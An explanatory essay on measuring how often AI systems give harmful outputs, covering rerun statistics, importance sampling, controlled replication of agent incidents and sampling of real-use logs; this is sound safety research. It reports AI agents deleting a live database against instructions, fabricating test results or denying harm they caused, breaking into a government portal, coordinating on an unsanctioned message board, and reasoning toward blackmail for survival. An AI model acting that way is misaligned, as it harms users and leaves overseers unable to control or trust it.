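Suppose the investigator reruns the patient's conversation 300 times and the chatbot gives the dangerous advice in six of them (these numbers, like the case, are invented). The estimated rate in context is 6 ÷ 300, or 2%. Another 300 reruns might easily have produced three dangerous answers or ten, so the estimate needs an interval. Shah uses the Wilson interval for reruns of agents. With n reruns, a harmful share p, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

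( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n ),

which here gives about 0.9% to 4.3%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n ), would give 0.4% to 3.6%. Its real weakness shows when no harmful answers turn up, because the interval then shrinks to exactly zero, as though 300 good answers had proved that a bad one was impossible.

Getting no harmful answers in 300 reruns is still compatible with a harmful-answer rate of up to about 1%. If the rate is p, the chance of no harmful answer in n reruns is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a thousand patients a month sent the chatbot a conversation like this one, a 1% rate could mean ten dangerous answers a month.

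With six unsafe answers in 300 runs, the company and the patient are each partly right. About 49 in 50 patients would have received safe advice from the same conversation, so this one was unlucky. But a 1 in 50 failure rate is far too high for advice about a blood thinner, and a few hundred test runs would have revealed it. The overall rate of such failures also depends on how often users have conversations like this one.

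The Wilson interval covers only the luck of the draw. It assumes independent reruns, the right context and a correct verdict on every answer. Judge errors are the easiest of these problems to put into numbers. If judging software catches 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, then

share flagged = 0.9 × true rate + 0.01 × (1 − true rate).

If the software flags 2% of answers, the true rate is then about 1.1%, and roughly three of the six flagged answers would be false alarms. A pharmacist should read all six, which takes a few minutes, and a good sample of the other 294 in case the software missed any.

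### Why one failed attempt to reproduce an answer proves little

If the behavior occurs in 2% of runs, there is a 98% chance that a single rerun won't show it and about an 82% chance that none of ten reruns will.

| Rate in context | Chance that a single rerun is clean | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 in 50 | 98% | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 |
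| 1 in 500,000 | 99.9998% | about 1.5 million |

One clean answer is unsurprising in every row of the table, so it does very little to show which row applies. A harmful answer on the first rerun is much stronger evidence, because it would be extremely unlikely if the rate were 1 in 500,000.

One answer per request isn't enough to rank two models reliably by safety. Angell and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests. The models looked equally safe when judged only on their most likely answer to each request, but with 10,000 samples per request, Qwen gave at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of the requests, compared with 74.0% for Llama.

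Agents also fail intermittently. Canale and Soulis had small models do back-office work for a simulated online shop. Of the 124 tasks the models failed outright on the first attempt, they completed 46 on both of two further attempts. Successes were no more reliable. When Canale and Soulis replayed 65 successful runs five times each from just before the first irreversible action, 24 of them failed at least twice. They also cite a dataset in which simply rerunning the task fixed only 6.9% of failures, so how often failures persist varies widely between systems and tasks. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer, inconsistency accounts for more of a model's errors and systematic bias for less. If that holds generally, a long agent task needs more reruns than a short question does, and each rerun also costs more.

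### Finding the point where harm became likely

Rerunning from the beginning gives one rate of harm for the whole answer. To find where the harm became likely, an investigator can keep the first part of the original output, have the model write the rest many times, and then repeat this with slightly longer first parts.

Suppose the dangerous answer had three sentences (these details are also invented). Of the continuations sampled from the start of the answer, 2% recommend the double dose. The figure is still 2% after the first sentence, which describes the drug correctly. It rises to 55% after the second, which remarks that the patient's dose sounds low, and to 100% after the third, which recommends doubling it. The remark about the low dose deserves the investigator's attention, even though the harmful recommendation came in the next sentence.

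Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied this method to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail a man over an affair. They took 20 chains of thought per model that had ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations from each sentence. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on the outcome, though anyone reading the transcripts would probably have blamed them. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. To establish this, they had to account for models that dropped an idea and returned to it a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed away. Ideas about survival disappeared after about one to four rounds.

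There may not be a single turning point. In another of their experiments, a misleading hint pushed a model towards a wrong answer, and the chance of that answer usually rose gradually as the model reasoned.

Shah resamples the steps of an agent's run in the same way. Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so an early step can look like the cause when it isn't. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome by more than chance. In the invented answer that would be the third sentence, because redrawing it would have spared the patient 45% of the time, although the biggest jump in the rate came with the second. It seems best to report the whole series of rates so that readers can see both. Shah validated the method only on small artificial models with causes planted in them. The alternative of asking another model to read the transcript and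 name the decisive step has worked poorly, with a best accuracy of about 14% on one benchmark that Shah cites.

Restarting an agent partway through also requires the state of its computer at that point. *MiRL* (2026), a method that trains agents by restarting them from transcripts of their own misbehaviour, had no snapshots of the computers because saving one at every step would have taken too much storage. It discards the transcripts whose state it cannot rebuild. That is reasonable in training, but an investigator who did the same across many incidents would be left with those that were easy to rebuild, and the behaviour may recur at a different rate in those than in the rest.

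### Rates too low for plain reruns

If a harm occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000, an investigator would need about 300,000 reruns to have a good chance of seeing it at least once. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the general problem. When an event is so rare that far fewer than one occurrence is expected in the sample, the count is almost always zero, and an investigator can't use that count to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10 billion from 1 in 100 billion billion.

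"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested ways to estimate how often a small model, given a random string of tokens, would pick one particular token as its top choice for the next. The models had one, two or four layers. The true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, came from about 4.3 billion samples per model and type of input, while each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls. Some methods searched for inputs that triggered the event, and others fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated into its tail. Both kinds beat plain sampling, and the search methods did better.

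Those searching methods use importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution where the event is common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues adapted the idea to a fixed context, which is the situation in a rerun. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

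estimated rate = average of h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model writes answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. Suppose the altered model recommends the double dose in one out of five answers, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The estimated probability that the original recommends the double dose is then 0.2 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 5,000. An investigator who takes 500 samples from the altered model gets about 100 dangerous answers, while the same number from the original would most likely include none.

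To build the altered model, Angell and colleagues take the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and partly remove it while the model writes. Removing too little produces few harmful answers, while removing too much produces answers that the original would hardly ever write, which makes the weights erratic. So they blend the altered model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, and use a tenth of the requests to find the best combination. Their estimates agreed with brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000.

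Their test of made-up facts is the most relevant to a wrong dose. The models answered harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the nonexistent Pacific tree octopus. Importance sampling did at least as well as plain sampling in this test, but its advantage was smaller because the models made things up fairly often.

The method needs the model's weights, so in most incidents outsiders could apply it only with the developer's help. If the altered model rarely makes the kind of mistake that caused the incident, a limited sample can miss it, and the estimate will be too low. The brute-force figures are rough, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. Some published estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, are far too low for brute force to check. An investigator can reasonably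 conclude from such a figure that the rate is tiny, but shouldn't quote it as a measurement. The experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations but did not test them.

Another method, multilevel splitting, divides one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If an event requires passing six thresholds in turn, with a 1 in 10 chance of passing each one after passing those before it, its probability is 1 in a million, but no single stage is hard to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu, applies this to the test problem from Wu and Hilton. The method starts with a population of points that represent the model's internal state just before it picks a token, and scores each point by how close the target token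 is to being picked. It discards the lowest scorers, copies the rest, shifts the copies slightly at random, and raises the threshold. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the estimate.

Parulekar and Liu found that the searching methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and that the best extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Splitting came closer on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and it needs more computation than the extrapolation method. Some of its worst underestimates arose because the distribution it assumes for the internal states didn't fit the real one. The better choice depends on which error does more harm, and a regulator worried about missed dangers might well choose the extrapolation method because it tends to overestimate. Even the reference values are uncertain for tokens this rare, since a probability of 1 in a billion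 rests on about four expected hits in 4.3 billion samples.

Splitting in this form cannot yet replace a rerun, because it estimates how often random inputs lead a tiny model to one particular token. An investigator has one input and wants to know how often a large model gives a whole answer with a certain meaning. Importance sampling with an altered model fits that question more closely.

### When the original situation is gone

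If the developer has retired the model, it may offer to rerun the conversation on the model's successor, but the result could be badly misleading. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models transcripts of an AI misbehaving, presented as the models' own earlier turns, and recorded whether they continued the misbehavior. Recent models continued it much less often than older ones, and for Anthropic and OpenAI models at least, release date mattered more than size. Another model had written the transcripts, so the experiment is not quite the same as rerunning a real incident. Still, it is good reason to expect that a successor will look better than the model that did the harm. Even if the successor gave 300 answers without misbehaving, that would not set an upper limit on how often the old model misbehaved.

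If memory or tool records have been lost, the investigator can write several plausible versions of the missing part, rerun each one, and report the range of rates. If the versions give 0.1% and 20%, the incident's rate in its original context is unknown, however many times each version was rerun. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so a rerun should look to the model as much like the original use as possible.

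## Which circumstances did the harm depend on?

Rerunning an incident gives a rate of harm for the whole context but doesn't show which part of the context mattered. To find out, an investigator can use controlled replication, which means rebuilding the incident in two versions that differ only in the suspected cause and running the system many times on both.

Suppose the software in the invented case had fetched a leaflet for tablets of half the strength, which made the patient's correct dose look too low. With that leaflet, the chatbot gave the dangerous advice in 6 of 300 reruns. The investigator swaps in the leaflet for the right strength, changes nothing else, and gets no dangerous answers in another 300 reruns. If the leaflet made no difference, all six dangerous answers would fall in the first batch only about 1.5% of the time, so the advice probably depended on the leaflet. If the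 second batch had produced five dangerous answers, the investigator would have to test something else, such as the notes in the chatbot's memory.

### The same incident with and without the hazard

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used controlled replication to test public reports of harm by AI agents. Their framework, ROGUE-AI, turns each report into a causal claim: an agent with a certain task, in an environment that contains a hazard, takes an action that causes harm. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is

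**effect = Pr[harm given do(hazard)] − Pr[harm given do(no hazard)]**

The "do" means the experimenter adds or removes the hazard instead of looking for cases where it was already present. In the invented company's logs, the wrong leaflet might turn up mostly for patients with complicated prescriptions, whose conversations would be riskier whichever leaflet the software fetched. Swapping the leaflet within one conversation avoids that problem.

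Wang and colleagues use the Replit incident as their main example. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business community for software founders, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user, Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent also reportedly fabricated test results. It told Lemkin that rolling back the database would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

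The suspected cause was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which SaaStr considers the most significant of Replit's changes. The fix is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the shared database caused the deletion.

In the rebuilt incident, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search in a demo application during a code freeze. Testing and the live site share a database, which is documented in a project file. The test setup recreates one of that database's tables, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the matched version, the agent has the same task and reason to run the tests, but the tests use a temporary database, so running them does no damage.

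After each session, ordinary code, not a model, inspects the database to decide whether the agent caused harm. For other incidents, it checks files, payment ledgers, sent mail or network logs. The agent's own account doesn't count, which is sensible because Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

Across five models, agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database, and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. The shared database was clearly enough to lead some models to wipe the records, but the rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna, a small OpenAI model, never wiped them in six sessions, or in 60 more that Wang and colleagues ran later. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash presumably account for most of the deletions. An investigator who asks whether the deletion was typical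 therefore has to specify the model.

### What makes a replication valid

Wang and colleagues set five conditions for a replication.

| Condition | Requirement | How it applies to the Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | With the hazard present, some way of acting causes the harm | A deliberately reckless script wipes the live records |
| Harm needs the hazard | Without the hazard, no way of acting causes the harm | The same script leaves the live records intact |
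| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Code compares their files, tools and prompts |
| Natural path | Doing the task normally leads to the hazard, with no stronger inducement than in the report | Developers routinely run tests after a repair |
| Fidelity to the report | Details come from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | A "claim card" links each element to a sentence in the report |

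The difference between the harm rates with and without the hazard is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that replication if the hazard is reachable, the harm cannot occur without it, and nothing else differs between the two conditions. Whether the estimate also applies to the original incident depends on whether the replication reaches the hazard by a natural path and how closely it matches the report.

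A replication's fidelity to the original incident is harder to check than the rest, as the Replit case shows. The AI Incident Database describes "unauthorized destructive commands", but the rebuilt agent does its damage by running a routine set of tests. Running tests is an easier mistake to make, so the replication may overstate how readily an agent would do what Replit's agent did.

Some of the other replications don't meet the conditions. In seven that produced harm, every matched version differed from the hazard version in something besides the hazard. In two more, a malicious mail server copies every message, so any email the agent sends counts as harm. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. The harm rates were nearly the same, at 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, but in 5 of the 11 cases the two sets disagreed on whether the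 incident recurred. The average over many replications therefore seems more reliable than the result for any single incident, which limits what an investigator with only one incident can conclude.

### Results across 108 replications

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to collect 253 reports and compare them with the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. According to one headline, an agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. After excluding incidents that weren't caused by an agent's decision, they built 108 replications of 96 incidents.

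Five models then worked through each version, usually three times. With the hazard present, sessions ended in harm 18% of the time for GPT-5.6-luna, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25% for GPT-5.6-sol, 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the matched versions without the hazard, the rate was at most 1%. Nearly all the harm in these replications therefore came from the hazards rather than from agents doing damage at random.

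Few individual incidents resemble those averages. Wang and colleagues repeated 15 notable replications at least 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. Seven ended in harm in at least 90% of the repeats, five never did, and three did in 40% to 70%. Across all the models, differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained only 2%. The Replit case is an exception, because the model mattered a great deal there.

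### Common responses to ordinary hazards

Many of the reported failures are what current agents commonly do when they meet a particular hazard, and the hazards are often mundane. Of the 72 incidents in the catalogue that caused harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker. In one, a user asked an agent to reorganise documents that Apple's iCloud service had moved online, leaving empty placeholder files on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals, which destroyed the documents. GPT-5.6-luna made the same mistake in 28 of 30 repeats. Two commercial coding products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, made it in all three of their sessions. Losing the documents was the expected result for these agents, even though a user could reasonably call it a freak accident.

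Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model would repeat the harm if it chose again. In each of 208 harmful sessions, they returned to the moment just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times. They classed only 14 sessions as "rare slips", in which the model repeated the harm in fewer than three of the five tries and in none of three further tries. In the other sessions, the agent had usually reached a point where harm was likely.

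Rare slips could cause more than 14 in 208 real incidents. Each replication had about 15 sessions with the hazard, three for each model. A mistake with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has only about a 1.5% chance of appearing in 15 sessions, so the harmful sessions available for study were bound to be mostly the routine kind. The better evidence is that 57 of the 108 replications produced harm in so few sessions, which would be very unlikely if most of the incidents had been one-in-a-thousand accidents in the contexts the replications recreate.

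To identify causes within a session, Wang and colleagues changed one element just before the harmful step and had the model choose again. An element counted as a cause if changing it at least halved the harm and adding irrelevant text of the same length did not. At least one change passed this test in 118 of the 208 sessions. Removing the task's request for the harmful step or the pressure to take it was enough in 63 sessions. In 53, a warning helped wherever it appeared, which suggests that the agent had never seen the hazard. In another 42 sessions, the agents usually repeated the harm even after a warning in the last output they read, and no other change helped. Nearly all of these 42 sessions came from Gemini and DeepSeek.

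More than one change worked in 62 sessions. Such an incident may have no single cause. The invented chatbot might recommend doubling the dose only if it has the wrong leaflet and the patient mentions a missed dose, in which case changing either would prevent the advice. An investigator who tests only the leaflet would correctly find that it mattered, but could wrongly conclude that the patient's wording did not.

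The content of a warning made a large difference. In replications that a model had repeatedly failed, 85% to 98% of sessions ended in harm without a warning. When a note after each tool output stated the hazard and its consequence, such as "the tests drop the production database", Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of 40 sessions, and no other model exceeded 62%. An irrelevant note of the same length left the rate at 83% or more, so the improvement did not come from the extra text. Restating the user's rule left the rate at 67% to 80%, so a company that responds to an incident by repeating its instructions more firmly may do little to prevent another.

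### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public files. The prime minister said the agent had tried different techniques to get the information it was looking for (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Officials found no evidence that it had reached personal information.

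In the replication, the agent can enter the restricted part of a statistics portal through a browser with a saved sign-in. The five models did so in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 sessions of the matched versions. The only session without harm was one of GPT-5.6-luna's, and that model entered the restricted area in 21 of 30 repeats. Taken alone, these results would make the Medicare incident look typical.

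But the real agent got in by another route, exploiting a flaw in the software. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's email to the Australian government, which said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". The replication shows that agents readily use a sign-in someone has left available, but it can't show how often they would look for a flaw in a server and exploit it. The real agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. An investigator should therefore not cite 14 of 15 as the rate for the Medicare incident.

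### The message board

Wang and colleagues recreated only the beginning of the attack on Hugging Face, in which METR had found that agents with impossible tasks set up a message board and began to cooperate there. The replication ran 70 agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in separate containers (isolated software environments). Half of the agents could not finish their work because another agent had been given the key they needed to decrypt a file. One line in the configuration listed a shared board, which the agents were neither told to use nor forbidden to use.

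Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for it, the first 62 seconds after the run began. In the matched version, the same line listed a read-only copy of some files and the board still existed, but none of the 70 agents posted. The fair comparison is between all the agents in each version, 11 of 70 against 0 of 70. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000 if every agent had acted independently. The agents did not act independently, because they could read each other's posts and one request may have prompted the next. Repeating the whole experiment with new groups of agents would better show how reliable the effect is.

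The result makes the first step of the Hugging Face incident look much less strange, because agents on an unrelated model also turned to a shared channel when they were stuck. It is not evidence of how readily they would go on to attack another company. The agents never even exchanged a key, because none that held one opened the board.

### What the 89% figure includes

Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of their replications. They count a replication as successful if at least one session with the hazard ended in harm, and the 89% figure combines very different kinds of success.

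| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| Harm in the main runs, with a statistically clear difference from the matched version | 32 |
| Harm in the main runs, but no clear difference | 23 |
| Harm in the main runs, with no matched version to compare | 2 |
| Harm only with older or weaker models | 23 |
| Harm only after later rounds of revisions and reruns | 16 |
| No harm from any model | 12 |

In the main runs, the five current models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. The other 51 were diagnosed, changed and rerun until a model caused the harm or no permitted change remained. A change could only remove something the report lacked, restore a detail it contained, or give the agent more turns, and the matched version received the same change. Even with these limits, rerunning until harm occurs will find harm in more replications than a single attempt would. The 53% figure is therefore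 more relevant for judging whether current agents typically make a mistake, and 32 replications, or 30%, have strong statistical support.

Reproducing the harm with an older model is still informative. An agent once sent about $441,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger. GPT-5.6-luna did not repeat this mistake in 60 sessions, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did. The mistake may have been ordinary for the agents of its time and rare for later ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is newer than the five models, also caused harm less often than they did. On the 63 replications it could complete, it caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the others.

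The 51 replications that produced no harm in the main runs do not establish that the original incidents were anomalies. After 15 sessions without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20%, and after 30 it could be as high as 11%. Three sessions, the usual number for one model, are far too few to estimate the rate. If none of the three is harmful, the rate could still be as high as about 56%, and if all three are, it could be as low as 44%.

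Missing information caused many of the failures. Eleven of the 51 needed a product detail that the report had omitted, such as whether a chat window displays images, which can send private data to an attacker. Of the 12 that no model reproduced, seven involved destructive commands or cloud services, and the reports on them included little of what the agent had read beforehand. Wang and colleagues had to fill these gaps with neutral defaults. They often didn't know the original model or its system prompt, so their results describe what current agents do in a plausible reconstruction. Someone with the company's complete records could remove most of this uncertainty by running the original model in the original context and changing only the suspected cause.

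### How often the hazard comes up

A replication puts the hazard where the agent is likely to encounter it, so its harm rate doesn't measure how often the harm happens in real use. An agent could misuse an available sign-in almost every time and still cause very few incidents if it seldom encountered one. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review spanning billions of evaluation and training runs.

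What an investigator can calculate from the effect is how much harm a fix would prevent:

harm prevented = exposure × share of exposure with the hazard × effect.

In the invented case, the wrong leaflet raised the chance of dangerous advice from about zero to 2%. If the software fetches that leaflet in two conversations a month, and all of them carry the same risk, correcting it prevents about one dangerous answer every two years. If the software fetches it in 5,000 of the 500,000 monthly conversations, correcting it prevents about 100 a month. The replication gives the same 2% in both situations, so the investigator has to check the company's logs to find out how often the software fetches the leaflet.

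## How often does the behaviour occur in real use?

Reruns and replications start from a known incident, so to find the overall rate, an investigator has to go through records of ordinary use. Changing the denominator or the definition of "harmful" can change the result a hundredfold.

### What to divide by

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes three denominators that a hospital could use to calculate a rate of harm involving AI. The narrowest unit is the model inference, which is any output the system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of them. The next is the AI-assisted decision, which is a recommendation from the system together with a clinician's response to it. The broadest is the patient encounter, which counts if an AI system was active during it, even if the system did something trivial. The same injuries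 produce a different rate under each denominator.

Hospitals can't yet use all three. Most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI, although Santoro thinks better logging could fix that. Use is much easier to measure for driverless cars, because companies record the miles driven. It is harder to measure in hiring. Nearly every large American employer uses software to track job applications, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI has shaped.

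The hypothetical chatbot has the same problem. Suppose it gives 250 dangerous answers in a month, each to a different user and all in reply to questions about changing a dose.

| Denominator | Number in the month | Rate of dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replies about medicines | 2,000,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Conversations about medicines | 500,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Users who ask about medicines | 200,000 | 1 in 800 |
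| Conversations about changing a dose | 25,000 | 1 in 100 |

All four rates are correct. The 1 in 100 rate is the relevant one for someone about to ask whether to change a dose. A health official who wants to know what share of users received dangerous advice needs the 1 in 800 rate. Engineers may prefer the rate per reply, but that rate would fall without making anyone safer if the chatbot began splitting its answers into shorter messages.

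A rate per person depends on the length of the period. If a user faces the same 1 in 800 risk every month, the risk over a year is about 1.5%. One agent run may last two minutes and another two days, so the rate per run can rise simply because people give agents longer jobs. An investigator may do better to count hours of work or actions taken.

A good denominator includes every occasion on which the harm could have occurred and few on which it couldn't. People will disagree about which occasions to include, so an investigator should publish the counts as well as the rate to let readers recalculate it with a different denominator.

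### Reading a random sample

Suppose the investigator doesn't yet know about the 250 dangerous answers. They pick 20,000 of the month's 500,000 medicine conversations at random, and pharmacists read them and find dangerous dosing advice in ten. The estimated rate is 10 ÷ 20,000, or 0.05%, which comes to about 250 conversations a month.

Another sample of the same size might have contained six dangerous answers, or fifteen. Statisticians usually model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. Under that model, finding ten is compatible with an expected count of 4.8 to 18.4, so the 95% interval for the month runs from about 120 to 460 dangerous answers. The company received one report that month, so it probably heard about fewer than 1 in 100 of them.

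The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many harmful answers the pharmacists find. If they find k, the margin of error is roughly 2 ÷ √k times the estimate. To get within 20%, they would need to find about 100, which means reading about 200,000 conversations.

It is cheaper to read more of the conversations where the danger probably lies. The pharmacists could read 10,000 of the 25,000 conversations about changing a dose and 10,000 of the other 475,000. They would then expect about 100 finds in the first group and none in the second. The investigator has to weight each group by its real size:

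overall rate = (25,000 × 1% + 475,000 × 0%) ÷ 500,000 = 0.05%.

Dividing 100 by 20,000 without the weights would give 0.5%, ten times too high. The result for the second group also needs some caution, because even with no dangerous answers found in 10,000 conversations, the rest could still contain about 140 a month.

### Screening every conversation

A company may prefer to use a classifier, software that labels each conversation as dangerous or safe, on all 500,000 conversations. Suppose it flags 90% of the dangerous conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.5% of the safe ones (its specificity). If 250 conversations are dangerous, it flags 225 of them, along with 0.5% of the 499,750 safe ones, or about 2,500. Only about 8% of the roughly 2,700 flagged conversations are dangerous.

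A company that published the flagged total as its number of dangerous answers would overstate the problem about elevenfold. In principle, the investigator can correct for the errors, as with judging software in a rerun, by solving for the true rate:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate).

In this example, the correction gives (0.545% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%), or 0.05%, which is right. But it works only if the investigator knows the false alarm rate almost exactly. If they assume a rate of 0.45%, the same flags raise the estimate to about 530 dangerous answers a month, and if they assume 0.55%, the estimate falls below zero. Measuring the false alarm rate that closely would take tens of thousands of conversations that people had already checked, and the investigator could use those to estimate directly how often dangerous answers occur.

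The classifier is more useful for deciding what people should read. Pharmacists could read all 2,700 flagged conversations and find the 225 dangerous ones. They could then read a random 20,000 of the unflagged conversations, where they would expect to find about one of the 25 that the classifier missed. If they find exactly one, the month's total is between about 225 and 365. That range is much narrower than 120 to 460, and getting it requires reading only about 2,700 more conversations.

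Reading the unflagged sample matters because classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, the classifier had usually underestimated how severe the content was. A classifier that has learned to spot doubled doses of blood thinners might miss nearly every case where the chatbot tells a heart patient to stop taking a tablet, and an investigator who read only the flagged conversations would not find the missed cases.

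### Forecasting from a small test

Before a launch there are no logs to sample, and tests cover far fewer queries than the deployment will. Jones and colleagues developed a way to predict rare failures in a large deployment from a small set of test queries. For each query they measure the rate in context, which they call the "elicitation probability". A query can have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and never produce one in the test, so measuring the probability captures risk that a pass-or-fail result would miss.

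Most of the risk often comes from the few worst queries, and a larger deployment contains worse ones. The method therefore estimates how the worst probability grows with the number of queries. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which is higher for more dangerous queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, shows that the tails of very different distributions often take one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel. For the highest scores it gives approximately a straight line:

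log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 questions on the invented chatbot. One question in ten has a probability above 1 in a billion of drawing a dangerous answer, one in 100 has a probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 above 1 in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, those probabilities have exponents of −9, −6 and −4, so each tenfold increase in the number of questions moves the exponent a third of the way to zero. If the pattern continues, the worst question among 10,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst among 100,000 about 1 in 60. The company could expect some users' questions to draw dangerous answers fairly regularly, even if it had seen none in its test.

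To measure such small probabilities, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated how likely a model was to write one exact harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They had another model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a company deciding whether to launch, and the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

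A model can word harmful advice in many ways, so one exact sentence represents it poorly. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that signalled harmful advice. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce an answer containing the keyword more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions, though these choices may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

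A tenfold error is tolerable in an early warning, but it would turn 250 dangerous answers a month into 25 or 2,500. The line also depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the top ten. In the experiments, the deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and a real service may receive millions of times more queries. Above all, the method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. A company can approximate this by testing on past conversations, but it can't foresee a change in what people ask.

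A forecast made before the incident is useful evidence for an investigator. If the company's own tests predicted several dangerous answers a week, the company has little basis for calling the first one to reach a hospital an anomaly.

### Copied articles in 20 million chats

OpenAI has offered a figure to support its description of outputs in the New York Times's lawsuit as "highly anomalous". The Times and other publishers accuse the company of copying their articles, both to train its models and in ChatGPT's answers. In September, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that the company's expert had searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the articles at issue and found 24 instances of verbatim copying, or 1.2 per million conversations. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be about 0.8 to 1.8 per million.

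OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The lowest rate would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so it must have been calculated from a larger total, perhaps of messages. All the rates are tiny, but they don't all measure the same thing.

Most of the 20 million conversations presumably had nothing to do with news. Dividing by all of them shows how much of ChatGPT's use involves copying, but a publisher may want to know how often ChatGPT copies an article when somebody asks for one. That requires a count of such requests, which OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse.

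The definition of copying matters even more. Microsoft, another defendant, searched 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 59,545 of those conversations, or about 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with the publishers' content. Using a stricter threshold on the same logs, the company counted only 24 responses, about 2,500 times fewer. Sixteen shared words may be an ordinary quotation, so the larger figure isn't a count of infringements, but readers need both figures to see how much the result depends on the threshold.

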